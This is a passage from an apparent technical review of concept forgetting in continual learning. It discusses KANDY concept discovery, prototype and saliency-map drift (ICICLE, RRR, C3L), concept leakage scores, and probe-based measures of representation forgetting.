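Sequential training gave better task alignment than joint training in all six comparisons, by an average of 14 points on KANDY-1 and 24 on KANDY-2. Label accuracy fell by one to five points on KANDY-2 and did not fall on KANDY-1. Sequential training seems to have helped here, whereas in most of the earlier experiments it was a handicap that a good method could reduce. Lorello and colleagues suggest that a jointly trained network has to discover many concepts at once, while sequential training introduces them gradually.

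However, the comparison favours sequential training in one respect. In sequential training, all 32 images in a batch come from one task, half with each answer, which allows 32 × 15 × 16 = 7,680 different triples. A joint batch of the same size, drawn at random from 20 tasks, contains on average only about 19 triples whose images share a task. The triplet loss can therefore contribute much less in joint training, which also has no replay buffer.

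The CNN results are some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. In sequential training, removing the triplet loss clearly lowered task alignment for the two pretrained backbones but hardly affected the CNN, which was still 14 and 32 points ahead of its jointly trained version. Most of that lead must come from the order of the tasks, replaying old answers, or both. A joint run with batches arranged by task would help separate these causes.

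### The concepts were not the expected ones

A unit can align perfectly with a task just by encoding the task's answer. If a unit is active exactly when the rightmost object is a red triangle, it distinguishes the "yes" images of task 10 from the "no" images, but it doesn't represent "red" and "triangle" as separate concepts. A model can therefore get a high task alignment score without learning concepts that people would recognise.

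Lorello and colleagues compared the units with human concepts by computing the same kind of score using the annotations instead of the answers. They also measured how independent the units are of one another, on a scale where 100 means no two units are correlated.

| Sequence | Backbone | Match with annotations, in sequence | Match, joint | Independence, in sequence | Independence, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
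| KANDY-1 | CNN | 58 | 66 | 63 | 96 |
| KANDY-1 | ResNet-50 | 62 | 70 | 73 | 89 |
| KANDY-1 | ViT | 60 | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| KANDY-2 | CNN | 60 | 65 | 82 | 52 |
| KANDY-2 | ResNet-50 | 58 | 62 | 71 | 58 |
| KANDY-2 | ViT | 58 | 56 | 77 | 55 |

Concepts learned through joint training matched the annotations better than those learned through sequential training in five of six comparisons. Neither kind of training came close to recovering shapes and colours, since random concepts would again score around 50. Lorello and colleagues acknowledge that the sequential networks found solutions related to the tasks, but "not the ones we had hypothesized".

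Independence is higher with joint training on KANDY-1 and with sequential training on KANDY-2. The score is easy to misread, because a unit that never changes has no correlation with any other and so raises it. The correlation charts for the ViT show several such unused units, especially on KANDY-1 without the triplet loss.

Training in sequence made the concepts more useful for telling "yes" from "no", but usually less like the properties a person would name.

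### How much did the networks forget?

Lorello and colleagues plot retention over the task sequence. On KANDY-1, label accuracy declines slowly, and forgetting is modest for the pretrained backbones. Forgetting is visibly greater on KANDY-2, where the CNN has clear problems late in the sequence. Task alignment starts low on KANDY-1, rises over the next few tasks and then stays fairly level. They conclude that the networks keep the concepts that mattered for earlier tasks.

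The alignment curve is weak evidence for that conclusion. After each task, the score covers the test images of all tasks so far, so good alignment on new tasks can hide a decline on old ones. A matrix of alignment scores for each task after each training step, like the accuracy matrix used in continual learning, would show whether alignment on old tasks declines.

KANDY-1 may also be an easy test of forgetting. In *The KANDY Benchmark*, Lorello, Lippi and Melacci (2024) trained ordinary networks with replay on the same 20 rules. When trained on the rules in sequence, a CNN reached 74%, a pretrained ResNet-50 72% and a ViT 70%. Joint training gave 73%, 71% and 70%, so networks without a concept layer did no worse in sequence either. The difficulty seems to lie in recognizing the objects in the images, because Aleph, a program that infers logical rules, scored 88% to 96% when it received perfect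 descriptions of the objects instead.

### What it means to forget an unnamed concept

In CLE4EVR, a model forgets "red" when its red unit stops responding to red objects. A discovered unit has no concept label to be checked against, but an experimenter can still test, without annotations, whether it responds to the same images as before. This test measures how stable the unit's activation pattern is.

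A unit's response can change between tasks and become more correct. Suppose ten test images contain three red objects, two yellow ones and five blue ones. A unit is active for the red and yellow objects after one task, and only for the red ones after the next. Its response has changed on two of the ten images, which looks like forgetting, but its accuracy as a detector of red has risen from 80% to 100%. A unit could also stay perfectly stable while responding to a mixture of properties that no person would use as a concept.

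Only ground truth can distinguish these cases. The KANDY images have annotations, so an experimenter could find the annotated concept that best matches each unit after a task, then track that match through later tasks. The experimenter would be assigning the meaning after the fact, but could still measure its loss. Lorello and colleagues compare with the annotations only at the end of training, so their comparison can't show which matches existed earlier and disappeared.

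Measuring stability is complicated because swapping two units everywhere, or exchanging 0 and 1 in one unit everywhere, leaves every Hamming distance the same. Four units allow 4! × 2⁴ = 384 such rearrangements, all with the same triplet loss. If units swap during training, a direct comparison shows a large change even though no information has been lost, so the experimenter should match old and new units first.

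Liao, Han and colleagues (2026) test the stability of a different type of discovered concept in *Plug-and-Play Compositionality for Boosting Continual Learning with Foundation Models*. Their method, CompSLOT, groups the patches of an image into a few "slots", which ideally correspond to objects such as a boat or a life jacket. After each of three tasks, they extract slots from the same first-task images. They then find the best one-to-one pairing between slots from different stages and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. In their examples, the similarity stays high. They test correctness separately by comparing the slots with the true objects and their outlines.

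Liao and colleagues attribute the stability to concepts recurring in later tasks. But recurrence alone doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, as MuCIL's results on birds without concept replay showed.

### Can the stored concepts drift?

In principle, recomputing the buffer allows meanings to drift. In the worked triple, the anchor's activations end at (0.8, 0.3, 0.75, 0.25), which round to 1010. Suppose a new task pushes the second activation from 0.3 to 0.7. The distances grow to 1.4 and 2.4, but their difference is still 1, so the loss stays at zero even though the rounded string has changed to 1110.

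Other triples, in which the positive and negative differ on bit 2, may counteract this change, but only until the end of the epoch, when the buffer replaces 1010 with 1110 and keeps no record of the old string. With ten epochs per task, an image from the first task of KANDY-1 has its string recomputed 190 times during the other 19 tasks, so small changes can add up to a large one. COOL, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce concept probabilities recorded before the new task.

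Recomputation can also make forgetting permanent. If a positive and a negative end up with the same string, every anchor is equally far from both. The triplet loss then equals the margin for every anchor, so this triple provides no training signal for separating them. Replaying the answers might still restore the difference.

Fixed strings would also have a drawback, because they would hold the network to concepts from its first few batches, when it had learned very little. Lorello and colleagues suspect that poor early concepts already hold back the CNN, which starts untrained. If they are right, bad concepts can survive recomputation, presumably because the network keeps learning to reproduce its own output. Drift is therefore possible but not inevitable, and it could be measured by keeping a second, frozen copy of the strings and counting how many bits change.

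### Later work

The same group's later work has mostly gone in other directions. In *The KANDY benchmark*, the journal version of the benchmark paper, Lorello, Lippi and Melacci (2025) add that vision-language models also struggle with most of the tasks. In their work on LTLZinc, Lorello and colleagues criticise KANDY for showing each task only once and relying on people to set the order. LTLZinc can generate many task orders from one formula, so it could be used to test whether the benefit of learning in sequence depends on the particular order in KANDY-1 and KANDY-2. In the doctoral thesis *Learning and Reasoning Over Time*, Lorello (2026) brings together both benchmarks and the concept-discovery method, and argues that the gradual order of tasks helps networks develop concepts on their own.

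Outside continual learning, *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a frozen backbone and a ready-made pool of unnamed concepts, such as the units of a sparse autoencoder. It adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best explains the bottleneck's current errors. On a sequence of tasks, such a frozen pool would avoid concept forgetting, as IN2's frozen units do, but it would have to contain suitable concepts for future tasks from the start. The KANDY networks, in contrast, can change their units when a new task needs different concepts.

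## Where a model looks in an image after it has learned new tasks

The units the KANDY networks discovered have no names, so it is hard to define when their meaning has changed. Another way to track meaning is to look at which part of an image the model relies on. If a unit for "webbed feet" first depends on the feet and later on the water around the bird, its meaning has changed, even if it still gives the right answer for most ducks. An experimenter can detect this without concept labels by comparing which parts of the same photograph two versions of the model rely on.

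### Prototypes that move to another part of the bird

ICICLE, the method of Rymarczyk and colleagues, makes image regions part of the model. Its concepts are *prototypes*, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of a training image, such as a warbler's wing. Each class has ten. The backbone divides an image into a grid of 49 patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers too, so the model can compare every prototype with every patch. If d is the distance between them, their similarity is

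log((d + 1) / (d + η))

where η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each prototype adds its highest similarity to the score of its own class. Its 49 similarities also form a map that shows which part of the bird it matched.

Each task gets its own prototypes, but all tasks share the backbone, so training on new birds changes the features the model computes for old ones. Suppose a wing prototype has distance 0.1 from the wing in a photograph and 1 from the tail. The similarities are 2.40 and 0.69, so the prototype matches the wing. After the model learns another task, the distances are 1 and 0.2 and the similarities are 0.69 and 1.79, so the prototype now matches the tail. It still adds 1.79 to the score of the right species, so the model may still classify the bird correctly.

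ICICLE limits this drift without storing old images. It keeps a copy of the model from before the new task and runs both versions on the new images. For each old prototype, it finds the best-matching patches and adds a penalty:

Σ |old similarity − new similarity| · S

S is 1 for the best-matching patches and 0 for the others. If the photograph in the example belonged to the new task, the penalty for the wing would be 2.40 − 0.69 = 1.71. Protecting only the best-matching patch gave the highest label accuracy, probably because it lets the model change its description of the other 48 patches. However, this penalty doesn't stop the tail from becoming a better match than the wing.

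Rymarczyk and colleagues measure drift by comparing a prototype's map just after its own task with its maps after later tasks. They divide the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one highlights, so identical regions score 1 and regions that don't overlap score 0. The table shows this overlap for CUB, split into four tasks, with the final label accuracy in per cent averaged over the tasks. LwM is a variant of LwF that is also designed to preserve attention maps.

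| Method | Overlap | Labels, task given | Labels, task not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.15 | 20 | 19 |
| LwF | 0.19 | 32 | 18 |
| LwM | 0.33 | 45 | 23 |
| EWC | 0.33 | 44 | 21 |
| ICICLE | 0.73 | 65 | 35 |

Two regions of equal size with an overlap of 0.73 share about 84% of their area, while an overlap of 0.15 means they share about 26%. ICICLE has an advantage on this measure because it trains the model to preserve the similarities used to make the maps.

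The drift also shows up in label accuracy in this experiment. When the model is given the task, accuracy rises almost in step with overlap. Without the task, the fine-tuned model classified none of the birds from the first three tasks correctly. The link from prototypes to labels is fixed, so the top layer can't adjust to prototypes that have moved.

Maps can also stay in place while accuracy falls. In one ICICLE run, accuracy on the first task's birds fell from 80.6% to 2.8% by the end when the model was not given the task, although the map overlap for that task's prototypes was about 0.7. When the model was given the task, accuracy was still 51.4%. Similarities to old prototypes had weakened overall, so newer species scored higher. Adding a constant to the scores of each old task raised accuracy from 2.8% to 23.3%. This correction can't change the maps, so the overlap stays the same.

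Freezing the weights would keep every map unchanged, but the frozen model learned later tasks poorly. A stable map is also not necessarily a good one, since a prototype that matches the sky after every task has maps that overlap perfectly. When Rymarczyk and colleagues initialized new prototypes far from the old ones, the new prototypes tended to settle on the background.

### Storing a map with each old image

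Most networks have no prototypes, so researchers compute saliency maps with a separate method. For CBMs, the most direct evidence is still Marconato and colleagues' 2022 finding that attribute supervision makes these maps more stable.

One common method is Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces many *feature maps*, each showing where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map A_k a weight α_k, which is the average effect that a small change in that map would have on the class score. The saliency map is

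max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k)

In an invented example with two positions and two feature maps, the weights are 0.5 and 0.1 before a new task, and 0.1 and 0.5 after it.

| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Saliency before | Saliency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Leaves | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The peak moves from the beak to the leaves. If a network's class score is the sum of these values, it is 2.4 both times, so the change does not show in the label.

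*Remembering for the Right Reasons* (Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to prevent such shifts. The method, RRR, stores a saliency map with each image in the replay buffer and penalises the absolute difference between the current map and the stored one. With Grad-CAM and a ResNet-18, each map takes up only 196 bytes. RRR is now used mainly as a baseline, but its evaluation is still useful because it measured attention both just after each task and at the end of training.

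The experiment began with 100 bird species and added the other 100 in ten tasks, with five training photographs per species. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked whether the highest point of the saliency map fell on the bird. The table shows how often it did at the end of training, and how much this rate changed on average for old tasks since the model learned them. The last two columns cover only correctly labelled images. TOPIC is a method designed for tasks with few examples. Changes are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

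| Method | Peak on bird, end | Change since learning | Correct labels with peak on bird, just after learning | Same, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 54.0 | −17.4 | 80.0 | 68.9 |
| ER with RRR | 58.5 | −15.6 | 82.1 | 70.3 |
| TOPIC | 72.7 | −0.9 | 91.0 | 88.4 |
| TOPIC with RRR | 74.2 | −2.1 | 92.8 | 89.1 |

With ER, the share of correctly labelled images whose peak was off the bird rose from 20% to 31%. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's attention can drift even when its labels are correct, although the correctly labelled images at the end may not be the same ones as before.

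RRR improved attention but did little to stop the drift. Among correct labels, the drop was 11.1 points with ER alone and 11.8 with RRR added. Adding RRR to TOPIC made both measures of drift slightly worse. Most of the benefit seems to have come from better attention when the model first learned a task. Adding RRR raised label accuracy after the last task from 19.8% to 23.6% for ER and from 26.2% to 29.2% for TOPIC.

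The shares in the last two columns probably come from an easier labelling test than these accuracies. The peak was on the bird in 72.7% of images, and according to the same analysis, TOPIC labelled 97.4% of those images correctly. On the same test, its label accuracy would therefore be at least 71%, not 26.2%.

### When the stored map is already wrong

RRR takes its target maps from the model it is meant to correct. If a model recognises a gull by the sea behind it when the photograph enters the buffer, the stored map highlights the sea, and RRR then penalises the model for looking at the gull instead. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) call this a self-referential drift loop in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*. COOL had a similar problem when trained without annotations, because concept replay preserved wrong readings of digits.

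The stored map for a single image stays fixed and can only preserve an error, so "loop" may be too strong a word for that case. But a model that has drifted also produces the maps for the next task's images, so errors can enter the buffer at every stage.

Elisha and colleagues propose a method called C3L, which takes its main targets from outside the model.

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visual attributes of each class, such as "curved beak".
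2. A segmentation model, SAM 3, marks the pixels in each buffered image that match these descriptions. An optional filter removes attributes that it rarely finds.
3. C3L merges the marked areas into one concept region, M. All other pixels are background.
4. During training, C3L computes a saliency map by *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the class score among the pixels so that their shares add up to roughly the whole score.

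Training then adds two terms to the ordinary label loss. The concept term uses saliency values scaled between 0 and 1. It is a cross-entropy between the saliency map inside M and a target of 1 for every pixel, so a pixel with saliency s adds −log s. A beak pixel adds 0.69 at s = 0.5 and 0.11 at s = 0.9, while background pixels add nothing.

The stability term is

1 − cos(current background map, stored background map)

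The term penalises a change in the pattern of background saliency but not in its strength. Suppose two background pixels had saliency values of 0.4 and 0.2 when the image entered the buffer. If they are now 0.2 and 0.1, the cosine between the old and new values is 1 and the term is zero. If they are now 0.1 and 0.2, the cosine is 0.8 and the term is 0.2.

The second term still uses a map from the model itself, and Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that this will let background cues already in the stored map weaken rather than disappear. They expect the cues to weaken because the shares add up to the class score, so a larger share for the concept region leaves less for the background.

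They tested this on birds from the first of ten tasks. The concept region's share of the class score rose from 52% after the first task to 72% after the last, while the background's share fell from 46% to 28%. They tracked attention through the whole sequence only for C3L, not for RRR or plain replay, so we can't tell from these figures how much drift C3L prevented.

### Better localisation is not the same as less drift

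The comparison with other methods uses CUB and measures how well each model's saliency map matches the outline of the bird after the last task. The score is the overlap, in per cent, between the bird and the half of the pixels with the highest saliency. These are the results for networks based on a vision transformer.

| Method | Mean overlap with the bird |
|---|---|
| L2P | 42.0 |
| RRR-ViT | 54.6 |
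| C3L | 59.9 |

RRR-ViT is RRR adapted to vision transformers. The evaluation used Grad-CAM for all methods, so C3L did not have the advantage of being scored on the kind of map it was trained with. But its training did direct saliency to parts of the bird, and Elisha and colleagues accept that better localisation is "partly expected by design".

The scale is also unusual because half of the image always counts as highlighted. If a bird fills 30% of the photograph, even a perfect map scores only 60, and a map unrelated to the bird would score about 23. These scores can't be compared with ICICLE's 0.73, which is a map's overlap with its own earlier version rather than with the bird.

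Like final concept accuracy, a single measurement at the end can't distinguish drift from attention that was wrong from the start. L2P, for example, keeps its backbone frozen and learns only small additional inputs called prompts, so its low score is probably due more to where it looked at the beginning than to drift. Measuring every model after each task, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did with their simpler test, would have distinguished the two causes.

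Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, has little to do with forgetting either, because Elisha and colleagues didn't train on a sequence of tasks. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 once, on 2,500 ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 8.6% before fine-tuning, 7.9% after fine-tuning with RRR and 20.2% after fine-tuning with C3L. This supports the argument that a model's own maps are poor targets when its attention is already wrong, but it doesn't show that C3L preserves good attention through later tasks.

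The evidence about labels is stronger. The table shows an ablation on CUB with the vision transformer. Accuracy is in per cent and forgetting is in percentage points.

| Version | Final label accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| C3L | 83.7 | 2.9 |
| Without the concept term | 73.7 | 5.2 |
| Without the stability term | 78.4 | 3.9 |
| Without both | 70.9 | 8.5 |

Removing the concept term lowers accuracy by 10 points but increases forgetting by only 2.3 points. Reduced forgetting therefore explains only about a fifth of the accuracy gain from the concept term, and most of the gain must come from learning the species better initially. The ablation scores only labels, so it doesn't show whether the maps became worse without the concept term.

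Part of the benefit of C3L's concept term may come from giving the model the object's location. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of objects, average incremental accuracy was 83.9% with C3L and 78.1% without the concept term. Using the outline of the whole object instead of its attributes gave 81.1%, which is about half of the improvement.

The gain also doesn't depend on the language model and SAM 3. On a dataset with human-made masks of object parts, C3L reached 58.8% with those masks, compared with 51.3% for RRR. C3L still had information about object parts that RRR lacked, so the difference reflects both that information and the method.

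### The same region can carry a different concept

A saliency map also depends on the method used to compute it. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and plain gradients pass earlier tests of sensitivity to a network's weights and data, while several popular alternatives do not. A map that barely depends on the weights is a poor measure of drift, because it will look stable even when the network has changed a great deal.

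The choice of saliency method also affected label accuracy. After the last bird task, RRR reached 23.6% with Grad-CAM and 21.5% with either plain or smoothed gradients. With C3L on ImageNet-R, four saliency methods gave accuracies between 80.9% and 82.7%. These experiments compare the methods as training signals but do not test whether they would agree on how far the same model's attention had moved. An experimenter could check this by computing two kinds of saliency map after every task.

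Even a perfect map would show only where the model looks, not which property it uses there. In CLE4EVR, a model that starts to call red objects green can still look at the same objects. If a unit for "black wings" came to respond to long wings, its map would still highlight the wings. Maps can reveal a shift from feet to water, but they can't show when concepts swap meanings, which caused most of the damage in the digit and shape experiments.

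C3L is even further from measuring concept forgetting, because it trains an ordinary classifier with no concept units. The attributes exist only as masks, and merging the masks removes the distinction between beak and wing. Elisha and colleagues leave CBMs to future work. In a CBM, each concept unit could have its own map, and after every task an experimenter could compare that map with the body part the unit is named after.

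## Why label accuracy misses the loss of concepts, and which measures detect it

To see what label accuracy can reveal about concepts, divide the test images into two groups: those on which the model predicts every concept correctly, and the rest. Let a be the share of images with all concepts correct, r the label accuracy on those images, and m the label accuracy on images with at least one wrong concept. Then

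label accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · m

A label test measures only the total, so a model with a = 0.9, r = 1 and m = 0 scores 90%, and so does a model with a = 0 and m = 0.9, which never gets all the concepts right. Label accuracy is therefore a good guide to whether the concepts are right only if r is close to 1 and m is close to 0.

In most of the earlier cases, m was high. On the even digits of MNAdd-Shortcut, a was close to zero for DER++, but it still got most sums right, so m was probably above 0.6. In MNAdd-Seq, the problem was a low r. The CBM trained with LwF read both digits correctly in roughly 40% of pairs but got only 18% of the sums right, so r was at most about 0.45.

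### Five reasons why labels stay right

Several combinations of concepts can give the same label, so training on the label doesn't favor the correct one. This is why reasoning shortcuts arise even if the rule is correct and fixed.

A learned top layer can also adapt to concepts that have drifted. Suppose the concept units used to output c and now output σ(c), where σ swaps two concepts. If the top layer changes from f to f′, with f′(c) = f(σ⁻¹(c)), then f′(σ(c)) = f(c) and every label stays the same. This can happen even if each combination of concepts has its own label. CI-CBM without distillation is a likely example. After 20 tasks, fewer than a quarter of its units still matched their names, but label accuracy had barely fallen, because each task retrains the top layer on the units' current outputs.

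Concept scores can contain information beyond whether a concept is present, which is called concept leakage. For example, scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both mean "present", but the top layer's output can differ between them.

A model may also predict the label without using its concept outputs, as MuCIL does. Wrong concept outputs then don't cause wrong labels, so m is lower than r only to the extent that difficult images produce both kinds of error.

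Finally, the test may repeat the combinations seen in training. The value of m depends on the test as well as the model. The model that gave four colours two names had m = 1 on images from within a task but got half of the mixed pairs wrong.

The table assigns each case to its main reason.

| Case | Why labels were misleading | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Seq, CBM | Reverse case: the top layer forgot addition, so labels fell further than concepts | Digit accuracy next to sum accuracy |
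| MNAdd-Shortcut | Several pairs of digits give one sum, and the ordinary test repeats the training pairs | Digit accuracy, unseen pairs |
| CLE4EVR | The rule only compares names, and the ordinary test never mixes tasks | Confusion matrices after each task, mixed pairs |
| MuCIL | The label bypasses the concept neurons | A new classifier trained on those neurons |
| CI-CBM without distillation | The top layer adapts to drifted units | Agreement between units and CLIP |
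| RetroCBM | Concept leakage between similar species | Replacing predicted scores with reference scores |
| KANDY networks | The top layer adapts, and the concept vectors carry extra information | Comparison with annotations, at the end only |
| ICICLE | A prototype can match another body part and still support the right species | Overlap between old and new maps |
| RRR and C3L | There are no concept outputs, and the background can support the label | Saliency maps |

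### When scores carry more than their names

Research on leakage in CBMs took shape in 2021. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that a unit can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that a top layer can use the extra information in continuous scores.

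*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives the example of a model that has to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Both are false for an image of a 7, so the correct concept values don't show that the digit is odd. But the model's scores for the two concepts preserve some of the image's structure. If 7s tend to get slightly higher scores for "is a 3" than 8s do, the top layer can use this difference to tell them apart.

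Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the extra information with the *concepts-task leakage* score, or CTL. For a true concept c, its predicted score ĉ and the label y, it is

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose half the images show ducks and half show geese, and the concept is "webbed feet". Every bird has them, so the true concept gives no information about the species, and I(c; y) = 0. If the unit gives every duck 0.7 and every goose 0.9, the score identifies the species perfectly, so I(ĉ; y) = H(y) and CTL is 1, the maximum. Concept accuracy is still 100%, because both scores round to "present". A companion score, *interconcept leakage* (ICL), measures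 the extra information that concept predictions carry about each other.

Both concept accuracy and label accuracy can therefore miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on images of simple 3D shapes, with different weights on the concept loss. Both models reached 100% accuracy on labels and concepts. The researchers then gave each top layer the true concepts instead of the predicted ones. One model did as well as a top layer trained on true concepts, while the other scored 67 points lower. Across eight versions of five datasets, CTL correlated with this shortfall, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84.

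*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case on real photographs. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and so many classes share the same concepts that a classifier trained on the true concepts gets only about 12% of the labels right. CBMs that pass continuous scores or vectors to the top layer reached 71% to 75% label accuracy, with concept accuracy of 98% to 99%. CBMs that round each concept to yes or no reached 9% to 10% label accuracy. About 60 points of the continuous models' label accuracy therefore came from information that the concepts don't name.

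A CTL near zero isn't always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for an ordinary CBM and 0.0017 for an architecture called ECBM, which scores so low only because it predicts the label from the image instead of the concepts. CTL also doesn't measure whether a unit's output matches the concept it is named for. A unit that outputs "absent" whenever the concept is present, and "present" whenever it is absent, carries exactly the same information as the true concept, so its CTL is zero even though its concept accuracy is also zero.

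Other tests approach leakage differently:

- *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much the continuous scores reveal about the label once the yes-or-no concepts are known.
- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one linear classifier on true concepts and another on predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the label. If those concepts predict the label better than their true values do, they leak.
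- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that they carry no information about the image or the class. A model that still predicts the class well must be getting its information from somewhere else.

The last of these works found strong leakage in label-free CBMs, the family to which CI-CBM and RetroCBM belong.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. When the list of concepts is incomplete, as in PartImageNet, a model without leakage can't be accurate. Leakage can also be compatible with correcting concepts by hand, provided that training minimises the label loss when all concepts have their true values. This position is reasonable for a model that trains once, but in a sequence of tasks leakage makes label accuracy even less informative, because the model can still predict labels correctly from information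 unrelated to the named concepts. Parisini et al. and Alshami et al. measured leakage in models trained once. Computing CTL after every task would show whether a model relies increasingly on leakage as its concepts drift.

### Three faults behind one final score

A low final score can have at least three causes: the model never learned a concept, it learned the concept and then lost it, or it still predicts the concept correctly but no longer uses it properly for the label. The invented example below shows all three in one model, with accuracies in per cent.

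| | Task 1 labels | Task 1 concepts | Task 2 labels | Task 2 concepts | Task 3 labels | Task 3 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 95 | 96 | – | – | – | – |
| After task 2 | 80 | 95 | 94 | 95 | – | – |
| After task 3 | 60 | 95 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 55 |

Final label accuracy is 60% on every task. On task 1, concept accuracy is still almost perfect, so the top layer must have forgotten how to map concepts to labels. On task 2, concept accuracy fell from 95% to 55%, which is concept forgetting. On task 3, concept accuracy was 55% from the start, so the model never learned these concepts well.

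Final concept accuracy distinguishes task 1 from tasks 2 and 3, but tasks 2 and 3 have identical final label and concept scores, so only the earlier rows distinguish them. Label accuracy fell by 35 points on task 1 and 34 on task 2, so these two tasks also look alike in the label matrix alone.

The fault in task 1 calls for a refitted top layer or a fixed rule, the one in task 2 for concept replay, and the one in task 3 for more annotated examples or better training. If label accuracy on task 2 had stayed at 94%, the label matrix would have shown no problem with that task, which is close to what happened in CLE4EVR.

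Final label accuracy on MNAdd-Seq does not show whether a model forgot earlier tasks or never learned them well. The CBM ended with a label accuracy of about 18% with both LwF and DER. Marconato and colleagues also report backward transfer on labels, which was −18.5 for LwF and −88.6 for DER. Adding these losses back over the eight earlier tasks gives an average accuracy just after learning of about 35% for LwF and 97% for DER. With DER, the CBM learned nearly every task and then forgot most of them, while with LwF it never learned many of them properly. Backward transfer alone would therefore make LwF look better at protecting old tasks. Marconato and colleagues recognise this and describe LwF's behaviour as pathological.

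The matrix averages over all the concepts in a task, so it can hide the loss of a single one. An experimenter can give each important concept its own column and test it on images from every task. The column would also show whether a model that learned "webbed feet" from geese recognizes them on ducks from an earlier task.

### What survives in the hidden layers

Ordinary networks have a similar gap between what they output and what they still represent. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) measured this gap by training a new linear probe on the network's features at each stage, using the old task's data. *Representation forgetting* is the drop in probe accuracy between two stages.

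On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, a network with no protection against forgetting classified 82.2% of the first task's images correctly just after learning them and 20.8% after the last task. A probe on the network's final features still classified 64.8% correctly. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a mismatch between the features and the output layer.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a fall in the network's own accuracy *shallow forgetting* and a fall in the probe's accuracy *deep forgetting*. They found that a small replay buffer prevents most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting takes a much larger buffer. Many boundaries can separate a few stored images perfectly, and the one the network learns may misclassify other images from the same classes. Pretrained networks showed hardly any deep forgetting.

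These findings make the CBM's failure in MNAdd-Seq less surprising, because its top layer had to relearn old sums from a small buffer. They also suggest another test for CBMs. When a concept unit no longer detects webbed feet, an experimenter can train a probe to predict the true concept from the backbone's features. If the probe succeeds, the features still encode the concept, and refitting the concept layer on some annotated images should restore it. If the probe fails, the backbone itself probably needs more training. CI-CBM's backbone is frozen, so its concept drift can't come from lost features.

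However, probes have a serious drawback for concept-based models. Davari and colleagues chose them partly because shuffling the features, which destroys no knowledge in an ordinary network, doesn't affect a retrained probe's results. In a CBM, shuffling changes what the concepts mean, and a retrained probe doesn't detect the change, as with MuCIL's concept neurons.

Several other measures of hidden representations also don't change when units swap places. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same images. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) recommends it for learning without labels. CKA can also exaggerate a loss. In an experiment by Davari and colleagues with two tasks from CIFAR-10, CKA fell to 0.22 in the last block of the network (1 means no change), but probe accuracy fell by only 5.7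 points.

*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) compares old and new features after applying the linear transformation that best aligns them. This transformation can also undo a swap. The paper's theory and experiments indicate that forgetting is stronger in deeper layers and starts later in wider networks. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) tracks effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the features use, and finds that it collapses as forgetting rises. These measures help explain where and why information disappears, but they can't show whether a named concept still has its meaning.

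### What each measure detects, misses and costs

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy after each task | Wrong concepts and when they went wrong | Leakage; recognition of the class instead of the concept | Concept labels for test images |
| Concept confusion matrices | Which concepts the model mistakes for which | The same | The same |
| Unseen combinations | Concepts that work only in familiar combinations | Consistent renaming, if the rule only compares names | New images with class labels |
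| Retrained linear probe | Lost information | Swapped meanings | Labelled images from old tasks |
| Correcting concepts by hand | A top layer that misuses concepts | Some leakage; any fault in the concepts of a model whose label bypasses them | True concepts for test images |
| Localisation | A shift to another part of the image | A new meaning in the same place | Earlier maps, or masks of the right region |
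| CTL | Extra information about the label | Swapped or inverted meanings; bypasses | Concept and class labels |

Concept accuracy after each task is the best single measure, because it directly tests whether the model's concepts still match their names and shows when a loss occurred. Confusion matrices use the same data and also show which concepts the model confuses. If a model classifies every 4 as a 9, a reasoning shortcut is a likely cause, while errors spread over all the other digits suggest that the model has lost the concept of 4.

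High concept accuracy on birds can be misleading. Alshami and colleagues tested six CBMs on SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute differs from what is normal for the species. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, although five of the six had concept accuracies of 95% or 96% on ordinary photographs. They seem to have memorised a list of attributes for each species. Forgetting can't explain this result, because the models trained on all the data at once. But if a continually trained model later loses concept accuracy on birds, it could be losing memorised lists rather than the ability to recognise attributes in an image. Experimenters should therefore run a test like SUB before the training sequence continues, and again at the end.

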